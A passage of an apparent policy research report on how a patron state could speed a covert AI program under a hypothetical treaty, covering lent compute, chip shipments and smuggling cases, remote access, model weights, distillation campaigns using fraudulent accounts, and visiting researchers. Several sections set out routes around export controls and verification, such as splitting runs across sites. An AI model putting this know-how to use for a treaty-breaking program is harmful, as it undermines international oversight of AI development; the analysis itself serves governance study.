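| 5,000 | 5.6 years | 3 months | Over 5 years |
| 20,000 | 17 months | 3 months | 14 months |
| 100,000 | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | Under 2 months |

The same loan saves one recipient five years and another a few weeks. The table assumes that the recipient's data and software are ready and that nothing else is delaying the program. If a state had 20,000 chips of its own but its engineers still needed a year to prepare the run, it could use those chips for smaller jobs during that year, and the patron's chips would save no time until the preparation was finished.

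A single successful training run is also a small part of the work, because developers run many experiments before they commit to a large run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. At about $2 per H100-hour, close to the rental price Epoch used for Grok 4, $9 billion buys 4.5 billion hours. That is 18 times what Grok 4's training took, and a recipient with 100,000 borrowed H100s would need about five years to match it. A recipient could need less compute than OpenAI, which was developing several products, and could skip many of the experiments by following methods that others had already published.

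Runs also fail. If the recipient with 20,000 chips had to start again after getting halfway, its 17 months would become 25.

The finished model also needs chips to run on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separates the compute that the largest developers use for research, training and inference (running trained models). A covert program has no paying customers, so it could manage with less inference than OpenAI. But a government that wanted thousands of copies of the model doing research around the clock would need a large cluster for as long as the work continued. If the patron withdrew its computing power after the training run, the model would lose much of its usefulness even if the recipient kept it.

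### What a patron could spare

The compute for one such run is small compared with what now exists. Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI Data Center* that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. Together, those chips would complete Grok 4's training computation in about twelve hours. A loan of 100,000 H100s would be 0.5 percent of the total.

According to Pilz and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China about 15 percent. If China's share were the same for all AI chips, it would have the equivalent of about three million H100s, and lending 100,000 would take 3 percent of them. China's share is uncertain. In the same data, it grew to about 40 percent by early 2022 and then fell, and Pilz and colleagues are not sure whether the growth was real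 or came from gaps in their data. They also warn that a supercomputer's location does not determine who owns it or can use it.

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest single site in November 2026 was in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts. xAI's Colossus 2 followed with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. Epoch thinks such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

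Under Epoch's assumptions for Grok 4, an H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment need about 1.4 kilowatts. A cluster of 20,000 would draw about 28 megawatts, and one of 100,000 would draw about 142 megawatts, roughly a seventh of New Carlisle's capacity. Epoch notes that operators can divide a data center among several users, so a patron with one site the size of New Carlisle could set part of it aside without stopping work on the rest.

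Such a loan becomes easier each year as the largest data centers grow. Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, held the record for computing power in August 2024 with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, and New Carlisle reached 300,000 in June 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the record has doubled about every seven months. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

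How much computing power a patron can spare depends on who is using its chips as well as how many it has. Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to developing the most advanced models, so a patron could reassign many machines without slowing its own best developers. Epoch expects that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years, and the patron would then have to give up more to lend chips.

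A patron's government would also need the cooperation of whoever owns the machines. Private owners held about 85 percent of AI supercomputers in 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. France could promise Israel a reprocessing plant because a state commission controlled the technology, though it still needed Saint-Gobain to build the plant. An American president who wanted to lend 100,000 chips would need the help of a company such as Amazon or Microsoft, with its shareholders and thousands of staff. The Chinese government could probably pressure its companies more easily.

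A few countries besides the United States and China are acquiring significant amounts of compute. The first phase of a computing campus near Abu Dhabi is a 1-gigawatt cluster, and its first 200 megawatts could power well over 100,000 H100s. The United Arab Emirates has enough electricity to host a training run of that size. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours, and the country consumed about 173,000 gigawatt-hours in 2025, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

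The UAE and Saudi Arabia both need American approval to buy advanced chips, so either would risk its future supply by lending chips to a covert program. Kroenig found that nuclear suppliers were less likely to give sensitive help when they depended on a superpower, and nearly every country with a large stock of American chips depends on Washington for future deliveries.

### Shipping chips to the recipient

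A patron could send the recipient chips to install at home, much as China sent Pakistan uranium. Licensed sales give an idea of the quantities. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures on American licenses for exports to China. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, officials approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked for between December 2025 and May 2026. The figures include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu.

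The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, both at least about as fast as an H100. Running together, they could match Grok 4's training in under two weeks. But few arrived. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress there had been "very few shipments" compared with the licenses granted. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that opposes the sales, argues that even small numbers help China because its own chips are worse.

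The United States attached conditions to its chip sales to China, as Norway did when it agreed to sell Israel heavy water. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to US customers, and buyers must screen out unauthorized remote users. A patron could drop such conditions, but it would lose the protection they give it against the recipient.

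US chip sales to the Gulf show how long delivery can take. In November 2025, the United States allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi state-owned one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Ata's *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips* reports that the first chips reached the UAE by May 2026. If a Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, 35,000 of them would finish a training run of Grok 4's size in about four months.

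At the Abu Dhabi campus, the buildings took longer than the chips. Governments announced the project in May 2025, and its builders enclosed two 100-megawatt halls within about a year. A manager with nearly thirty years in the industry told Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that he had never seen construction go so fast. Even so, the first 200 megawatts were still not running seventeen months after the announcement. A recipient without a finished data center could therefore wait a year or more to use the chips it received, and construction would set its schedule.

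Humain's orders are also spread over years. The company told Semafor that it expected to need 400,000 chips over four years (*Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*). Its latest deal with Nvidia covers about 27,000 (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). If the companies reach final agreements, about 6,000 of those should arrive from late 2026 and the rest from mid-2027.

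Smuggling cases suggest what a state might obtain without a patron. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, alleging that they had arranged $2.5 billion of orders through a company in Southeast Asia and that at least $510 million of the servers went to China, as AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. One defendant has pleaded guilty, one has pleaded not guilty and the third is at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The same article covers five American prosecutions with 14 defendants, and a Taiwanese indictment over 130 servers, of which 74 allegedly entered China.

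Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes a separate American case involving more than $300 million of equipment. Adding this to the $510 million gives about $810 million, which would be about 20,000 chips at an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server.

If one buyer had received all of these chips and put them in one place, it could have done a run of Grok 4's size in about 17 months. That is a rough estimate of how long an unaided program would take, and a patron lending 100,000 chips would shorten it by a little over a year. But China is an unusually well-connected buyer, and a small state under close watch might get far fewer chips. The alleged number could also be too high in one case, and there could be larger undiscovered shipments.

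### Using the patron's machines from a distance

The quickest way for a patron to help would be to give the recipient remote access to its own data centers. The buildings already exist, only data has to cross a border, and the recipient's engineers could start as soon as the patron cleared other users off the machines. A patron that enriched uranium for the recipient in its own plant would still have to ship the uranium.

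Chinese companies have done something similar commercially by renting computing power. American rules already barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad without a license, as officials reminded exporters in guidance reported by Quartz (2026). But Chinese companies could still rent chips they didn't own, including in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). For more than two years, Singapore's companies could buy the chips for their own data centers without a license, and Chinese firms used such capacity to train and run models, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*.

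Washington closed much of this gap in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit also covers companies from other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s.

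A training run the size of Grok 4's would take 37 years on 750 H100s. Splitting a large job among linked sites does not avoid the limit, because officials count those sites together (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

The rule also extends license requirements for chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the UAE, with an exception for buyers that Washington has approved in advance. These measures work because American companies design the chips and want to keep selling them. They would do little against a patron that made its own chips, or that already had them and did not expect to buy more.

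Remote use gives the patron the most control. It can see how much computing the recipient is doing, limit it, or end it within hours. The Soviet engineers who left China in 1960 could not take the installed equipment at Lanzhou with them, but a recipient whose patron cut off a remote account would have only the files it had already copied home. If that happened during a training run, the recipient might have a partly trained model and no machines to finish it on.

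### Hosting the recipient's facility

A third possibility is for the recipient to own or control a data center on the patron's soil. The patron would provide land, power and protection, and the recipient's staff would run the machines. Foreign companies already do this openly in the Gulf. Nebius, an AI cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts at Humain's planned Saudi site from late 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Humain has set aside another 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer. Either block would be enough for about 35,000 H100s.

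Hosting computers in the patron state protects the recipient from the kind of raid that destroyed Iraq's and Syria's reactors, since an attacker would have to bomb the patron. This protection appears limited. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's military named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target in a video.

The National, citing Reuters, reported in September that the UAE was reworking its plan for a 5-gigawatt campus into a network of smaller sites, some of them underground. A strong patron such as China or the United States would be much harder to attack, but few states would want to put their most secret program inside a country that could seize it.

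The three forms trade speed against the recipient's independence.

| Form of help | Wait before training starts | If the patron withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped to the recipient | A year or more, unless the recipient has a data center ready | Recipient keeps the chips but loses repairs and new supplies |
| Remote use of the patron's data centers | Probably days or weeks | Recipient loses the machines at once |
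| Recipient's facility on the patron's soil | Short if the patron has a building to spare, otherwise a year or more | Recipient may lose the building and everything in it |

A recipient that feared its patron might change its mind, as Khrushchev did, would have good reason to ask for chips first and accept the delay. One that wanted a single model quickly would do better with remote use. Either could do both, training on the patron's machines while it built a data center at home.

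### Could a recipient manage without a patron?

Some capable models needed far less compute than Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. That is a fifteenth of Grok 4's total, though Epoch's range runs from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Its estimate for Doubao-pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, is 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic's comments suggest that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, while Epoch estimates $490 million for Grok 4.

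At the rate calculated for Grok 4, a state with 5,000 H100s could do a run the size of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in under five months. Using a patron's 100,000 chips would shorten that run by only about four months, compared with more than five years for a run the size of Grok 4's. Even the 750 chips that an embargoed company may rent without a license could finish the smaller run in about two and a half years.

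This is good evidence that a covert program with modest aims might not need a patron's compute, but weaker evidence about a state that wants to match the leading AI developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a strong model in early 2025, but others had far surpassed it by late 2026. The cost of its final run also excludes the experiments Anthropic ran to learn how to train it.

GPT-5 is a similar case. Epoch thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole. Epoch also expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with its next main model.

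Which of these cases applies would depend partly on the agreement. If it capped training at about 10²⁵ operations, a cheater could get ahead with a few thousand chips and a run like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so a patron's computing power would save little time. If it allowed training up to the scale of Grok 4, a cheater would need a much larger run to get ahead, and a patron could save it years. A patron's help would therefore matter less under strict limits, unless those limits also took away the chips that states already had.

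Spreading a run over several small sites could also make a patron less necessary, because a recipient might use whatever machines it had or could rent. Plenty of compute exists outside the giant sites. Epoch's database of large data centers covered only about 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, and Epoch says that sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would need less than a third of that power, so it would not have to be split up to stay under 100 megawatts.

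The evidence on splitting chips among sites is less encouraging for a recipient with only a few thousand in each place. Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, and The National reports that dividing clusters can reduce performance, though it gives no figure. If performance fell by half, 20,000 scattered H100s would take nearly three years to complete a training run of Grok 4's size, instead of 17 months. American officials evidently think spread-out computing is useful enough to regulate, since they count linked data centers as one.

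## Models and researchers from a patron state

A patron with no chips to spare could instead hand over a trained model. Of all the inputs to an AI program, model weights come closest to a finished weapon design supplied with its fissile material, because the recipient can skip the data collection, experiments and training run. The patron can also copy the weights at almost no cost and keep the original, whereas China reduced its own stock when it gave Pakistan 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

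There is no AI treaty for states to breach, so the evidence comes from companies that publish their models, sell access to them, or try to stop rivals from copying them.

### What a copy of the weights gives

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article on a Mozilla report. It would fit on a portable drive and could be downloaded over a one-gigabit internet connection in about three and a half hours.

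Someone who holds a model's weights avoids usage limits, price changes, and the risk that the developer retires the model, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. The developer's safeguards also matter little. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face then defended itself with an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

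A patron state that shared a model's weights with another state could not take them back. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Even if the patron shared the weights privately, it would lose the same powers over the recipient. Moscow could withhold the prototype bomb it had promised China, but it could not have recalled weights that China had already copied.

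The recipient can also train the model further on its own data. AI Central notes that efficient methods can adapt a general model to a specialized task within hours on a single high-end chip. Teaching a model to reason better across many kinds of problems takes far more computing and a large supply of practice tasks.

The recipient would still need chips to run a donated model, and Mozilla recommends 64 or more for Kimi K3. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A recipient with only a few chips could therefore have to use a weaker model than the one it was given.

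### What the weights leave out

Developers who publish weights usually keep the training data, code and methods private. Mozilla counted 16 notable open-weight releases, and none came with a full account of the data. A state that received only weights would have one model but not the data, code or methods to build the next. It would be like Pakistan with its borrowed uranium but no enrichment plant, except that it could use the weights as often as it liked.

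Knowing how to train a model efficiently may help a secret program more than receiving the model itself. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148, about the same as Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which scores 147. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train its model and that xAI used 86 times as many. At the rate calculated earlier for Grok 4, 20,000 H100 chips would finish a training run of Kimi K2.5's size in about six days, compared with 17 months for one of Grok 4's size.

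Skill explains only part of that difference. Epoch thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, and Moonshot had six more months of other people's discoveries to learn from. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of training on answers from Claude, Anthropic's model. But even if better methods explain only a small part of the gap, they could help a recipient with few chips as much as a large loan of computing power would.

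Finding those methods takes many experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese companies that can learn from what American ones publish, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A willing patron could hand over its records, including those of failed experiments, so the recipient would not have to repeat the work. A thief who copied only the weights would not have these records.

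### How far behind the free models are

A model secretly supplied by a patron state helps the recipient only through what it adds to the open-weight models the recipient could download for free. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. More recent measurements range from about two to seven months.

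AISI measured the lag in cyberattack skills, which a covert program might value more than general ability. It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on a long simulated attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a similar lag for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3.

The newest figures come from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who compares each open-weight model with the first public closed model to reach the same score. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese account of his work, most open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind at release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model that was 64 days old. On 3 December 2026, Kimi still led the open-weight models, and the Claude model was 93 days old.

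| What is measured | Source | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyberattack skills | AISI | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Length of task completed | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
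| Cyberattack skills | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability | Raschka, in HeadTopics | December 2026 | 2 to 3 months for the leading model |

The true lag is probably longer than the shorter figures suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on, and concluded that the public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from poor hosting, because testers often run Chinese models through outside companies. Epoch's own figures are also consistent with a longer lag. Epoch describes the average gap in May as 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

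A single average also hides large differences between skills. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". For coding, the gap may matter less than it did. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the commercial coding work that customers pay Anthropic for. By contrast, they say nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025.

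### What could change the lag

Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a closed-model doubling, so if both rates held, the open models would catch up after

$$\frac{4.4/5.5}{1/3.9-1/5.5}\approx 11\ \text{months}.$$

That is hard to believe, because open-weight developers have gained much of their speed by copying closed models, and copying can at most let them catch up. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.

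Two recent changes could lengthen the lag. American companies have become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers, and since November Washington has restricted Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, rather than six months, if it loses all its overseas computing. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so such delays would affect every state that relies on free downloads.

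Developers may also stop publishing their models' weights. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model but took 96 days to release those of Llama 3.1, according to RedMonk, and its newer Muse Spark is closed. RedMonk adds that Moonshot and Alibaba have tightened the licenses on their largest models. Stricter licenses would hardly deter a government that was already breaking a treaty, but later releases would delay its access to the weights.

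### The value of a secret gift

The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now, and all the published figures measure this lag. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower would need to reach the leaders' present position, which is a forecast and much less certain.

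While developers keep publishing weights, the backward-looking lag is a fair guide to how much time the gift of a model would save. A recipient without a patron can wait for the next open-weight release, so a secret copy of the best closed model on sale would save it about the length of that wait. On current figures, that is two to seven months, or perhaps a year if public tests understate the lag by half. A patron could save it more time by giving it a model that the developer had not released.

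Weights save a state much more time if it would otherwise have to train a model from scratch. If a state with 20,000 H100s had started a run of Grok 4's size in July 2025, when xAI released the model, it would have finished in December 2026. It could have downloaded Kimi K2.5, which scores about the same, eleven months earlier. Anyone can therefore already get most of the time savings that weights offer without a patron.

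An AI agreement could change this by banning open-weight releases above some level of ability. A state without a patron would then have only the last permitted models and whatever it could train itself, and the value of a gift would depend on the forward-looking lag. The state with 20,000 chips would again face its 17-month lag, or a much longer one if it did not know the methods. The gift would be more valuable still if the patron had secretly kept developing its own models for, say, two years, because it could hand over all of that progress in an afternoon.

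Free models also limit how badly a patron can cheat. Marshal Nie Rongzhen suspected that Moscow was giving China outdated equipment, but China had nothing better to compare it with. A recipient of model weights could test the model against the best free one the same day, and would have little use for it if it scored lower. But the recipient could not easily check for hidden flaws, because it could not tell from the weights what the patron had trained the model on.

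### Theft and distillation

A state can also get another country's model, or some of its abilities, without that country's consent, which can give it some of what a patron would provide. It can steal a copy of the weights, or it can distill the model by training another model on its outputs, which does not require access to the weights.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
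| Gift from a patron | The weights and, if the patron agrees, the data, the methods and people to explain them | Machines to run the model |
| Theft of the weights | A working model | The data, the methods and anyone to ask, as well as machines |
| Distillation | Some of the model's skills | A model of its own to train, and the compute to train it |

Stolen plans usually leave out something the builder needs to know. The centrifuge plans Khan stole did not cover a vibration problem that his engineers then had to solve. Missing instructions would be less of a problem for a state that stole model weights, because a copied model already works. The state would have difficulty only when it wanted to build a better model.

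Developers commonly use distillation to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* reports that OpenAI, in a February 2026 memo, accepted that distillation has legitimate uses but said it does not allow customers to create "imitation frontier AI models" from its outputs. The same month, Google reported frequent attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini model.

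Anthropic has given the most detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In June, Anthropic told two senators that accounts linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million more exchanges in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges. Anthropic sells Claude and favors strict export controls, so it has reasons to stress the problem. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to design changes, not distillation.

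The speedup from distillation is harder to establish. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security, cites an estimate that Anthropic's first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. That is about 25 to 60 times the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of training R1. The paper also argues that such competitive firms would be unlikely to make this effort if it didn't help them. It acknowledges that a proper test would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which nobody outside the companies can do.

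Epoch AI's measurements suggest that distillation helps substantially, but within limits. When researchers trained smaller models on R1's outputs, the largest scored 72.6 percent on a hard mathematics exam, against R1's 79.8, but the smallest scored only 28.9. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold but cannot make up for having a tenth as much. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that distillation helps most in post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks, while the first and largest stage still needs huge amounts of computing power.

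The American crackdown is a rough test of how much foreign help matters, much as the Soviet withdrawal was for China. Z.ai planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one of Reuters' sources. It still hoped to finish by the end of the year until new limits on overseas computing threatened a longer delay. By that account, losing some of its access to American models delayed Z.ai by a month or two. This may understate the effect, because Chinese developers can switch to distilling from other models. Moonshot has reportedly begun using Google's and Meta's.

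Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's recent progress. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, quotes an American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

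These disputes would not matter to a recipient with a patron's help. The patron could supply as many answers as the recipient wanted, including the step-by-step reasoning that American companies hide from customers. If the patron gave the recipient the model's weights, the recipient could generate those answers on its own machines, and nobody could cut it off. The donated model would also help the recipient develop its next one, though mostly by bringing the new model up to the donated model's level.

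### Researchers and engineers

Foreign engineers seem to have helped nuclear programs most when they stayed until the plant worked. An AI researcher from a patron state would bring similar practical knowledge, such as which experiments had failed, how to tell early that a training run was going wrong, and which written recipes are incomplete.

Some AI knowledge spreads even when no researchers move between countries. Epoch AI reports that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although the developers had published little about how they made it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Knowing that a method works makes others more confident about spending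 money on it. A patron's researchers would have less to add where developers can copy a method this quickly.

But the people who copied these systems were already experts, so the examples are weak evidence about a late starter. A state without experienced researchers might read the same papers without knowing which details mattered. The closest nuclear parallel is Libya, which had centrifuges for years and could not make them work. Visiting researchers would probably save such a state much more time than they would a company like DeepSeek.

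The evidence on researchers moving between countries is mostly about where they want to work. Some leave the richest developers for smaller ones, as when OpenAI researchers left for the French company Mistral, but researchers are usually drawn in the other direction. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living, and that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

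A recipient that sent its researchers to train in a rich patron's laboratories could lose them, as Yugoslavia lost many of its best physicists. Hosting the patron's researchers would work better, though they would have to accept secrecy and stop publishing for a time. A government can order its own weapons scientists abroad more easily than the staff of a private AI company.

Hardware engineers might matter more than researchers if the patron supplied chips that few people know how to use. Nvidia's chips come with software that most AI engineers have learned. Huawei's Ascend chips have far fewer experienced users, and VOA reports that Huawei has worked directly with Z.ai and DeepSeek to build systems around the chips. Z.ai trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Ascend chips, according to AI Central. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the Chinese industry, thinks 2027 will be critical for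 learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs at close to the leading developers' performance. If Chinese engineers find this difficult even with Huawei's direct help, a foreign recipient of the same chips would need Huawei's engineers for months.

Chipmaking experts would help a recipient much more slowly. They could teach its engineers to run a factory, but even China's chip industry, which has far more resources than most states, still struggles to make enough chips for training. A covert program that must finish within a few years would gain more from the patron's finished chips.

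### Could a model replace the experts?

If AI models can do research, a patron state might not need to send anyone. A donated model could write the code, run the experiments and teach the local staff.

Models already do some AI development work that people used to do. CNAS describes how developers use strong models to write practice problems, clean training data, produce worked solutions and grade the answers of the model being trained. American companies also buy expert-written data from outside firms, and CNAS suspects that Chinese developers rely on distillation partly because China's expert-data industry is small. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader. A recipient of donated weights could do all of this work at home with a stronger model than it could build itself.

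Evidence is accumulating that models can do harder work. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks on unpatched versions for about $1,000 each. That is work for a skilled security specialist, and anyone can download the model. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training, though the company has a commercial interest in saying so.

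There is also good reason to doubt that a model could fully replace experienced staff. In AISI's main simulated attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for that step or the ability to keep following a long plan. A year-long research program would require more of both. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that AI's effect on AI research was noticeable at best and not yet "game-changing", though it expected this to change within a few years.

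A donated model also may not contain the knowledge that a recipient most needs. Developers train models largely on public text, which probably leaves out a company's unpublished methods. A patron could train the model on its internal records before handing it over, which would pass on much of what its researchers had written down but not their unwritten know-how. The recipient would also need compute to run the experiments the model proposed, and with few chips it would have to choose carefully which ones to run.

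A model is in one respect a safer form of help than a visiting expert, because a copy stays in the recipient state even if the two governments fall out. Libya's Egyptian staff went on strike when the two governments quarreled, and Soviet engineers left China on Khrushchev's orders. Hymans's main worry about foreign ties was that scientists would emigrate for better salaries, which also can't happen with a model.

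On present evidence, donated model weights could replace many of the junior engineers, data specialists and graders that a patron might otherwise send, but not the few people who have run a large training program before. The benefit would be greatest for a state that already had competent engineers but too few of them. A state as badly organized as Gaddafi's Libya might get some use out of a model because, unlike centrifuge parts, it could explain itself in plain Arabic, but the state would still need someone able to recognize when the explanation was wrong.

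## Whether a patron would help a covert AI program, and be caught

Compute, model weights and experienced researchers could all save a covert AI program time, but only if another government agreed to supply them and nobody stopped it. The evidence on both points is thin, since no agreement limits AI development and there are no cases to study. Researchers have written draft agreements and studied how governments could check compliance. Their figures are expert judgments, and many of these researchers want an agreement, which gives them a reason to think that checking would work.

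### Duties not to help

The fullest draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a five-hundredth of Grok 4's total, and would let inspectors monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist. Their draft borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, as did an earlier one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

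The ban on helping others goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which places its broad duty not to assist only on the nuclear-weapon states. Every member of the coalition would promise not to "assist, encourage, or share prohibited research", and the forbidden help includes funding, hosting, teaching and supplying chips. Scher and colleagues had in mind work spread across several countries, such as a company in one country employing someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each government would also have to prevent prohibited training by anyone on its territory, so a patron whose cloud company rented machines to a covert program could hardly use ignorance as an excuse.

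Members could sell chips to each other after giving notice, and the coalition's technical staff would normally approve these sales but refuse sales to non-members. The United States and China would both have to agree to any sale of chip-making equipment, even between members, because a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave.

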